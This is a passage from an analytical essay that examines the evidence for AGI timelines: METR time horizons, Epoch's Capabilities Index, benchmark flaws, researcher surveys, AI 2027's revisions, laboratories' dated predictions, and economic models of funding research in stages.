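METR has tried to fix some of this. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

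### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute, avoids relying on one set of tasks by combining the results of many tests. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and chooses the values that best reproduce the published scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch can compare two models that were given different tests, as long as results from enough other models link those tests. When the best models score near the top of a test, Epoch can add a harder one and keep the same scale. The units are arbitrary, like degrees Celsius, so a model with 10% more points is not 10% more capable.

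Epoch reports that the best score on its index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It puts the growth since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI puts the growth since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

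In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the index rises 14 to 16.4 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which fits METR's recent trend. This is only weak confirmation, because the rule was derived from models that METR had already tested.

The index hasn't started to flatten, as it should have if current methods were close to a limit. This is probably the best evidence the laboratories have. But the companies have also spent much more each year, and a steady gain that takes ever larger sums is consistent with diminishing returns, which the scaling laws predict for loss.

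Anthropic's progress may have sped up. METR sent four researchers to the company for 11 weeks and reported on 5 November that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and attributed most of it to researchers' use of AI.

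Outsiders can't check this properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying it could help competitors. METR also depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. METR says in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the acceleration but grants that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain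 much of the acceleration.

### From sixteen hours to a working month

Forecasters often extend METR's trend to a month of full-time work, about 167 hours. In 2025 METR expected models to reach that point between late 2028 and early 2031 if the trend continued, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). Starting from the newer figure of 16 hours, the horizon has to double about 3.4 times to reach 167 hours (167/16 ≈ 10.4, and log₂ 10.4 ≈ 3.4).

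| Doubling time | 50% success, from 16 hours | 80% success, from 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 16 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 35 months |

The last column starts from four hours, which Naam gives as the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, and assumes 5.4 doublings from there. METR tested that model in March 2026, so the dates in the table range from January 2027 to early 2029. Requiring higher reliability delays the date by six to 13 months.

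All of these dates depend on several assumptions:

- The horizon keeps growing exponentially, at one of these three rates.
- Claude Mythos Preview really had a horizon of 16 hours. METR gave that figure only as a minimum.
- METR's estimates of how long people need for the longest tasks are about right.
- Going from 16 hours to 32 is as hard as going from 80 to 160, which nobody has tested.
- Companies can keep increasing their compute and data and improving their methods as fast as before.

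On the last assumption, METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a serious obstacle in the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

Even if every assumption held, the resulting machine could do half of a certain set of month-long software tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that readers had taken METR's first graph to mean AGI within five years, when it revealed little about AGI. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all paid work to range over several orders of magnitude, so the trend in programming can't show when a machine will be able to do other work, such as running a hotel.

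### Paid and open-ended work

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, such as product animations, architectural drawings and small video games. Human judges compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. That result predates all the 2026 models, so it is a poor guide to what they can do. But models were already doing well on programming tests at the time, so the result showed how large the gap between test scores and paid work could be.

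More recent figures for professional work come mainly from the companies. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. On a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, the model met the demanding standard of answering correctly on all five attempts for 62.5% of the questions. It got at least one attempt wrong on the other 37.5%. On a test of longer assignments, which has been used on several companies' models, it scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost.

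Judgement has been harder for the models than engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A partial repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, but METR's November update is consistent with these results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

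Naam argues that the gap also exists inside the companies. He calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's records of its own research work, and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on the Capabilities Index and METR's trend are 33 and 41 times longer. METR had expected a gap of up to ten times, because an expert who knows a project works faster than a newcomer. Naam also thinks the gap is growing.

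His comparison is a strong reason not to read a benchmark horizon as a description of real work, but it is weaker evidence that progress is slow. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If the later tasks were harder, the success rate would understate the gain. Even so, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that the agents completed doubled from 23% in March to 46% in the autumn.

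Results on tests and at work should differ because researchers measure progress mostly on the kind of task that companies find easiest to train for. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and benchmarks of this kind are also much cheaper to run. Choosing a promising research question is hard both to train and to test because the choice may take years to prove right or wrong.

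#### Faulty tests

Some of the tests are also defective. In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions. In June, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the original problems.

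These faults don't all favour the companies. Scores are too high when a model has seen the answers, but too low when a faulty check rejects a correct solution. The models aren't necessarily worse than their older scores suggest, but those scores are unreliable, so private tests such as ARC-AGI-3 are safer evidence.

### Objections to language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks the whole approach is wrong. In September 2026 he was still calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Some of the reasons he has given over the years have held up better than others.

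One objection was that errors pile up. If a model has a small chance *e* of going wrong at each token and can never recover, its chance of getting through *n* tokens is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a model would complete a 10,000-token answer correctly about once in 22,000 attempts. But models can often recover from an early mistake. Some regularly finish programming tasks of several hours, because they run their code and try again when it fails. Recent results have weakened this objection more than any of the others.

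LeCun also argued that text leaves out too much of what people know about the physical world. In a 2022 interview he said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it, but that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Models soon answered that question correctly, but his more general objection still stands. He points out that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have read, and has learned from it how to move around a room. Robots are still well behind four-year-olds at this. How much this matters depends on whether the definition of AGI includes physical work.

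Marcus has long argued that neural networks do badly on problems that differ from their training data, and that they are unreliable even on familiar ones. The first claim is weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has done well on the ARC-AGI-3 games, even without OpenAI's memory software. He could fairly reply that the games all resemble one another and have clear goals, but they are much less familiar than the examples he used to rely on. His complaint about reliability has held up better. Few employers would keep an accountant who got only half of the long jobs right, and the 80% horizons and the spreadsheet results suggest that the models are still unreliable.

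Patrick Altmeyer, Andrew Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, object to a different sort of evidence. Some researchers had found that they could read facts such as a city's location from the numbers inside a language model, and other people took this as a sign that the model understood the world. Altmeyer and colleagues showed that much simpler methods also produce meaningful patterns. For example, a standard statistical technique for compressing data recovers features of interest rates that economists already use, and nobody thinks the technique understands economics. They also trained a simple formula to estimate inflation from the numbers inside a model that had read central-bank documents. The formula responded to sentences about growing numbers of birds much as it did to sentences about rising prices.

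They conclude that people are too ready to see a mind behind a pattern, and that researchers should state and test a hypothesis before making claims about AGI. Nothing that happened in 2026 weakens this advice. But it is a weak objection to METR's results, because a program that works is useful whether or not the model that wrote it understands anything. It applies more to people who conclude from a high score that a model has the general ability a person with the same score would have.

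## Dated predictions as tests of the assumption

A prediction can fail only if it sets a date and a standard for success. If a laboratory says "by the end of 2028 our system will do the work of a qualified accountant", anyone can check in January 2029. If it says only "we will build AGI", it can always ask for more time. The fourth premise of the complaint is that the organisations pursuing AGI avoid tests they could fail.

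A missed date would not prove that AGI is out of reach, but it should make people less confident, especially if the forecast was a bold one. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods can produce AGI, and a 60% chance that they will do it by 2028 if they can do it at all. If 2028 ends without AGI, the investor's confidence in the methods should fall to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 29%

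If the investor had given only a 10% chance of success by 2028, the same calculation would give 47%, so the miss would hardly matter. A company therefore learns little from making vague or timid predictions.

### What other researchers expect

Critics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The society's president chose 24 researchers to write a report on the future of the field, and 475 people answered the survey for it (AIhub, 2025). Most respondents were academics (67%), and 19% worked in corporate research (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth were students.

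The survey is best known for finding, as Salvaggio quotes it, that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The 76% is probably a share of the people who picked AGI, not of all 475, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI.

The question was also only about scaling existing technology, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within ten years from scaling plus one good new idea. In *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, Ticong (2025) left this limit out of a headline stating that 76% of AI researchers considered AGI an "unrealistic goal", although the article itself includes it.

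Nobody can score the 76% either, because the question gave no deadline and "current approaches" is a loose term. When AAAI ran the survey, companies were only starting to put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, so a sceptic could call the models of 2026 a new approach, while an optimist could call them the old one scaled up.

Other answers show more clearly what the respondents thought was missing. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), 84% believed that neural networks alone would not be enough. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and facts. Language models have since produced new mathematical proofs, which seems to count against this view. But many of those proofs were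 checked with Lean, a program that tests each step by formal rules, so supporters of the view could argue that symbolic techniques deserve some of the credit.

Salvaggio adds that 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. That preference is about what researchers should do, so someone who is sure that AGI is coming could share it.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 published AI researchers about AGI more directly. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that only four of them (3.9%) thought AGI could not be built. Another 22.3% thought it already existed, and 43.7% expected it within five years. Yet 52.4% also said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, a figure that Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* also reports. Even a random sample of this size would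 have a margin of error of about ten points. Still, the survey supports reading the AAAI result to mean that many researchers believe AGI can be reached but doubt that current methods will get there.

### Surveys that ask for a year

Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The respondents estimate the year by which this has a 50% chance of happening. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest results, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) compares the dates:

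| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The answers depend heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the 2024 answer was 2098, which is 56 years later. It is hard to see why the gap should be so long, because if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, no occupation would need people for technical reasons. Grace and her colleagues are not sure why either. The gap was even wider in 2023, when *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

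Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and employees of the leading laboratories were probably under-represented, because their companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. The organisers collected the answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026, and AI changed a great deal in between. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's method. Even so, the 2042 date is best read as a rough record of opinion in late 2024.

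The 50% year came 19 years closer while eight years passed. If researchers' forecasts had been unbiased, some later surveys should have moved the date later, but every one moved it earlier. There were only four surveys, each with different respondents, so this is only a hint that the field has tended to put the date too late.

Some of the smaller predictions can now be checked. The 2016 group expected AI to write high-school essays as well as a student by about 2026, and ChatGPT could write passable ones in late 2022. The 2023 group gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model. Models that finish 12-hour programming jobs half the time can very probably do both. But the 2016 group did not expect a machine to write a bestselling book until 2049, and thezvi, in *AI #196*, still found AI "remarkably bad" at writing in November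 2026.

### Forecasters who keep score

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters (people with good forecasting records) and the public for numerical predictions and later measures their accuracy, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted in Greek by Insider.gr. In spring 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed by the institute's very demanding definition. Assuming this happens, the median predicted year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

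A common way to score such predictions is the Brier score for a single event:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecaster's probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters therefore scored about 0.95 on this question and the experts about 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%.

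One question is weak evidence of anyone's forecasting skill. But the institute itself found in 2026 that recent test results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Its panel's forecast of 2050 may therefore also be too late, though models have done much better on tests than in paid work.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has earlier dates and easier targets. In July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028. To qualify, a single system must do well on a conversation test, a language puzzle and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game called *Montezuma's Revenge*. About 1,900 forecasters expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032, which would also have to complete tasks such as assembling a model car from its instructions. A referee could check all of these results, unlike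 a claim that a system is "human-level". The forecasts for weakly general AI may partly reflect when people expect someone to bother running all four tests on one system.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a story about the next few years. In it, AI systems take over programming and then AI research. Each generation helps to design a better, faster one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Kokotajlo had some credibility because he had correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips, among other things, in a 2021 essay.

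Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median date slipped to 2028 while the team was writing the story. They kept 2027 in the title because he still thought it was the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

The story contained many figures that could later be checked. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland estimated that the measurable quantities had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace during 2025, though most of the other predictions were on schedule. For instance, they had expected programming agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and the best score that summer was around 75%, though faulty checks in the test may have lowered it. At 65% of the predicted pace, a milestone that the story places 24 months ahead would take 37 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own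 work, but anyone can look up the scores and repeat the exercise.

The group, now called the AI Futures Project, has changed its dates several times:

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 (the group's model) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, previously late 2029) |
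| November 2026 | Intelligence explosion in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of programming three to five years later than before, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. 一色 (2026) gives the exact dates in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. Newspapers reported this as a retreat, and HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră cu privire la* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that things were going somewhat slower than in the story. Within months, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date earlier. The November update, listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), has the words "Will Happen in 2027 After All" in its title, referring to the explosion.

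The rows in the table are not strictly comparable, because they cover different events, and some come from a model while others are one man's judgement. But the group's forecast has clearly moved from 2027 or 2028 to the early 2030s and back in about 20 months. The group deserves credit for publishing these changes, which also mean that nobody should treat any one of the dates as precise.

METR's November report from inside Anthropic prompted the latest change and several others like it. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of these changes but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at under 50%. He complains that forecasters should have reacted months earlier to what the companies were already saying, and warns that some are now overreacting.

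The "automated coder" prediction is also hard to test. The group defines an automated coder as existing when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company is likely to face that choice, so somebody has to guess what it would do. It will be easier to tell, at least by early 2028, whether an intelligence explosion happened in 2027, because the effects would be hard to miss.

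Whether such a feedback loop would speed up or die away depends on what limits AI research. A million artificial researchers would help enormously if progress comes mostly from good ideas and good programming, but they would spend much of their time waiting for chips if it comes mostly from large experiments. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, calls this one of the biggest gaps in his thinking and says the loop could "fizzle out completely" or "go vertical". His forecast is broad, perhaps for that reason. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

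### Reasons the laboratories have given

All these forecasts come from outsiders, or from people who have left. Google DeepMind set out its own reasons for taking AGI seriously in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan for preventing severe harm from such systems. The plan rests on several assumptions about how AI will develop:

- Researchers will keep using today's kind of machine learning for the near future.
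- Nothing fundamental stops such systems at the human level.
- The timing is very uncertain, but powerful systems are plausible by 2030.
- AI might speed up AI research.
- Abilities will grow fairly smoothly as compute, data and effort increase, without large sudden jumps.

DeepMind's researchers argue for each of these, so the company has examined the question. The claim that AGI is "plausible by 2030" can't be proved wrong, because even if there is no AGI in 2031, it may still have been plausible in 2025. But a huge leap in ability without a matching increase in compute would contradict the claim about smooth growth, and outsiders could see that leap in public test results.

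A low standard of evidence makes sense in a safety plan. A city, for example, builds flood defences against floods that will probably never come. Investing in AGI is closer to paying to make an event happen, which calls for better evidence.

Elon Musk's legal dispute with OpenAI has made public some of the emails in which its founders discussed the matter. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better if somebody other than Google did it first. He evidently took it for granted that somebody would succeed, and was thinking about who it would be.

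A 2017 message to Musk contained more of an argument. According to the message, people think a problem is hard when clever researchers have failed at it for a long time, but neural networks, one of the oldest ideas in AI, had turned out to be right and had only lacked the hardware. Its second point was that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, so faster hardware would make bigger breakthroughs possible. This is close to the case for scaling, three years before Kaplan and colleagues published their formulas. The message did not include a date or a result that would have shown the argument to be wrong.

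In December 2018, Musk predicted that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant compared with Google unless it changed dramatically and found billions of dollars a year. OpenAI later raised the billions, so his prediction cannot be tested.

Judging by their private emails, the founders seem to have believed in AGI before they had investors to persuade, which counts against the most cynical version of the complaint. But because the emails were private, the founders did not risk public failure by writing them.

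### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. HotNews.ro reports that he called the second an internal goal and admitted that the company might fail completely.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had the intern it had predicted, which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The prediction would have failed if September had ended without such a system. But OpenAI wrote the definition, made the measurements and declared the result. Altman had given no numerical pass mark the year before, so the company could decide how often the system had to succeed and how much help it could receive.

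The agents seem to have needed a lot of help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Naam's estimate of a 16-minute horizon at 80% success also suggests this. But human interns need plenty of help too, and few managers expect them to get four out of five jobs right on their own, so the claim may be fair if "intern" is meant literally.

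An outsider could settle this fairly cheaply by choosing a few dozen research tasks that take people two or three days, giving them to the system, and asking researchers from elsewhere to mark the results without knowing who did the work. OpenAI would have to give up control of the marking. It could also publish the pass mark for the 2028 goal now, while nobody knows whether the company will reach it.

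OpenAI's safety rules contain a better-specified test. They reserve the rating "High" in AI self-improvement for a model that helps researchers about as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI wrote that definition in April 2025, well before any model met it. According to *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, the company gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating in November 2026. OpenAI was again the judge, but this time it couldn't tailor the definition to the model.

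### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Anthropic made the boldest official prediction in March 2025, when it told the White House in a submission on AI policy that it expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Fortune (2025) quoted Amodei that month as saying that it "could come as early as 2026", and noted that such predictions help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars being spent on hardware and energy. The submission is the better test, because a claim that something "could" happen is much harder to prove wrong.

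In its submission, Anthropic defined powerful AI much as Amodei had in his essay, including the comparison with Nobel Prize winners. The forecast fails if no such system exists by about the end of March 2027. Anthropic did not name anyone to judge the forecast, but outsiders can check much of it themselves because the company sells its models.

As of December 2026, the evidence is mixed. The forecast does best in mathematics. Thezvi reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field, and that Anthropic has used Claude to cut the machine-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This account comes from a newsletter, and Claude shared the work with a person. If the proof holds, though, no one could reasonably complain that AI is not good enough at mathematics.

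Other parts of the description still seem out of reach. Amodei's original essay included writing extremely good novels, and AI still writes badly. Even a 16-hour time horizon is well short of weeks of reliable work. A Nobel-level scientist should be able to design a useful test of AI, but the models in METR's November update could not. In its draft prospectus this autumn, Anthropic still described Powerful AI as something it hoped to build.

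So the forecast will probably fail unless something dramatic happens by the spring, though it may not fail by much. In one year, AI went from school olympiads to famous open problems, which a critic who dismissed the forecast in 2025 as pure marketing would have had trouble explaining. In January 2026, Amodei extended his timeline with a new estimate of one to two years. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but the 2025 forecast should still be judged by its original date.

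### Anthropic's measures of its own research

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures from its R&D Automation Index, which measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" with people supervising. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders can't repeat the exercise without access to confidential work. A rise looks like progress towards AGI, but Anthropic has not said what level by what date would be evidence against that progress.

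A related threshold is a more useful test because it could be reached or not. Anthropic watches for the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress, and said in September that it had not reached that point.

Knowing that Claude leads 26% of the work isn't enough to work out how much faster research goes. If Claude did that 26% instantly and made no difference to the rest, the whole would take 74% as long, and research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast, well short of double. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because some of what it leads may be work that nobody would otherwise have done.

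METR's visit to Anthropic produced the only outside estimate, the 1.9-fold speedup in capability scores. The confidence interval includes 2, so the estimate can't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Growth in test scores also may not be quite what the threshold measures. Despite these limits, the visit was a real improvement on a company evaluating itself.

### What happens after a miss

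The fourth premise is too strong if taken literally. Anthropic gave a date and a demanding description, and may soon be proved wrong in public. OpenAI gave two dates. Google has been more careful. Therandomarchivist quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Nobody could identify the point at which such a remark had turned out to be false.

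The laboratories have not said publicly what they would conclude if their predictions failed. If OpenAI has no automated researcher by March 2028, it can set a new date, and nothing it has announced would oblige it to reconsider its methods or spend less. Anthropic's prospectus comes closest to naming a consequence. thezvi reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, and notes its warning that it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. The warning covers how shareholders might lose money, but not how long Anthropic would go without closing the loop before deciding that it could not be done.

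## How much evidence a research goal needs before it is funded

The complaint's fifth premise is that spending on the scale of AGI research needs a test of whether anyone can reach the goal. This would be far too strict as a rule for all research. The scientists who began work on a malaria vaccine in the 1980s had no proof that one was possible, and they could only get that proof by trying to make one. But funders also reject projects for lack of evidence, often rightly. How much evidence they should require depends mostly on how much they would lose if they were wrong, and on whether they could stop in time.

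### Accepting and pursuing

A doctor may order a scan for a tumour even if she thinks a tumour is unlikely. She needs some reason to order the scan, but much better evidence to operate. The philosopher Larry Laudan made a similar distinction in science between accepting a hypothesis, which means believing it or at least treating it as true, and pursuing it, which means working on developing and testing it.

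Duerr and Fischer (2025) explain in *Rationally warranted promise* that believing a claim and deciding to investigate it call for different kinds of reasons. An analogy or a rule of thumb is weak evidence that something is true, but it can be a good reason to look into it. The 2017 message to Musk included reasoning of this kind in its argument that neural networks had been held back only by a lack of hardware. That argument gave OpenAI's founders a fair reason to try larger models, but a poor reason to believe that AGI would follow.

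Laudan proposed judging whether an idea is worth pursuing by how quickly it solves problems. Language models do very well by this standard, so a scientist could doubt that they will ever lead to AGI and still want to work on them. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, warns that people often misread disputes between scientists because "choosing" a theory can mean several things. The researchers who told the AAAI that scaling was unlikely to yield AGI were stating a belief, and they could still have voted to fund research on scaling.

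The lower standard comes with obligations. Duerr and Fischer quote the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who says that pursuing a hypothesis includes stating it as precisely as possible, drawing out its consequences and testing them. A laboratory that never says what it means by AGI is therefore pursuing the hypothesis badly, however much it spends. The distinction between pursuing a hypothesis and believing it also helps to explain the Commission's mistake. Companies may pursue AGI on thin evidence, but von der Leyen told a conference what the Commission expected to happen, which required evidence good enough to justify belief.

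### Peirce's economy of research

Nearly a century before Laudan, the American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce treated choosing what to investigate as an economic problem. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, argues that Peirce's 1879 note on the subject can be considered the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. In a 1903 lecture manuscript (available on FromThePage), Peirce wrote that hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", while checking each one takes a great deal of money, time, thought and energy.

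If Peirce is right, a hypothesis's chance of being true is only one factor in deciding which to investigate first. An unlikely hypothesis that someone could rule out in an afternoon may deserve attention before a likelier one that would take ten years to check.

Duerr and Fischer build on this. They ask first whether an idea is worth pursuing, given its likely costs and benefits, and then whether it is a better use of limited resources than the alternatives. They think competent scientists usually have to judge this rather than calculate it, and that a scientist's judgement should be consistent with her judgements of similar cases. Their account fits an engineering goal like AGI only loosely, because it is about scientific ideas, whose benefits they measure in things like explanatory power. But the demand for consistency still applies. An investor who funds AGI but would refuse to fund a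 fusion company with the same odds, costs and possible profits should be able to say why AGI is different.

A funder is in the best position when every possible result is worth having. Physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, whether it found the Higgs boson, as it did in 2012, or ruled it out. AGI research offers no such guarantee. If a very large model falls short, its makers can't easily tell whether the method has failed or needs ten times the compute. They may have a better product to sell, but they won't know whether AGI is reachable.

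### Paying in stages

Funders rarely have to decide everything at the start. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out how the chance to stop changes the evidence they need. They considered a project with these features:

- The funder pays as the work goes on and cannot recover what it has already spent.
- The benefit comes only when the whole project is finished.
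- Each stage reveals more about how large the benefit will be.
- The funder can stop at any stage and owes nothing more.

Let μ be the benefit the funder expects on present evidence, σ the standard deviation of that benefit (a measure of how uncertain it is), and *C* the expected cost of finishing. Roberts and Weitzman assumed that the possible benefits follow a bell curve and that σ shrinks in proportion to *C* as the work proceeds. The funder should then continue if

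*C* ≤ E[ *Y* | *Y* ≥ μ ]

Here *Y* is a random quantity that follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The right-hand side is the average of *Y* in the cases where it comes out at μ or more. For a project with an expected cost of 100, the formula gives these results:

| Uncertainty about the benefit (σ) | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
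| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 125 | 0 |
| 200 | −104 |

With no uncertainty, the benefit has to cover the cost. When σ is 100, the funder should start even if it expects a benefit of only 30, because it will finish the project only if the prospects improve. The project in the last row is still worth starting, although finishing it would do more harm than good on average even if the work were free. Similarly, a seismic survey can be worth buying at a site where drilling would lose money on average, since the oil company will drill only if the survey looks good.

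In this model, deep uncertainty about AGI is a reason to begin, though critics tend to treat it as a reason to hold back. The result depends on when the uncertainty goes away. If the early stages settle most of it, the funder can be lenient at first and stricter later. If most of it remains until late in the project, a funder with a long way to go should proceed only if the expected benefit covers nearly the whole cost. Roberts and Weitzman cite two economists who disagreed about which pattern is more common in research. The main model also excludes sudden breakthroughs, and AI researchers may be hoping for one.

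In AGI research, the decisive evidence could easily come late. If researchers can only find out whether the method works by building an enormous model, that test will be one of the most expensive stages of the research. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that if current trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

### A trial that can fail

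A simpler example shows what staged funding needs in order to work. Suppose that a goal is worth 1,000, pursuing it costs 100, and there is a 5% chance that it is reachable. If the funder pays everything at once, the average result is a loss of 50:

0.05 × 1,000 − 100 = −50

Now suppose that the first 5 of the 100 pays for a trial. A reachable goal passes the trial 90% of the time and an unreachable one 20% of the time. The funder stops if the trial fails.

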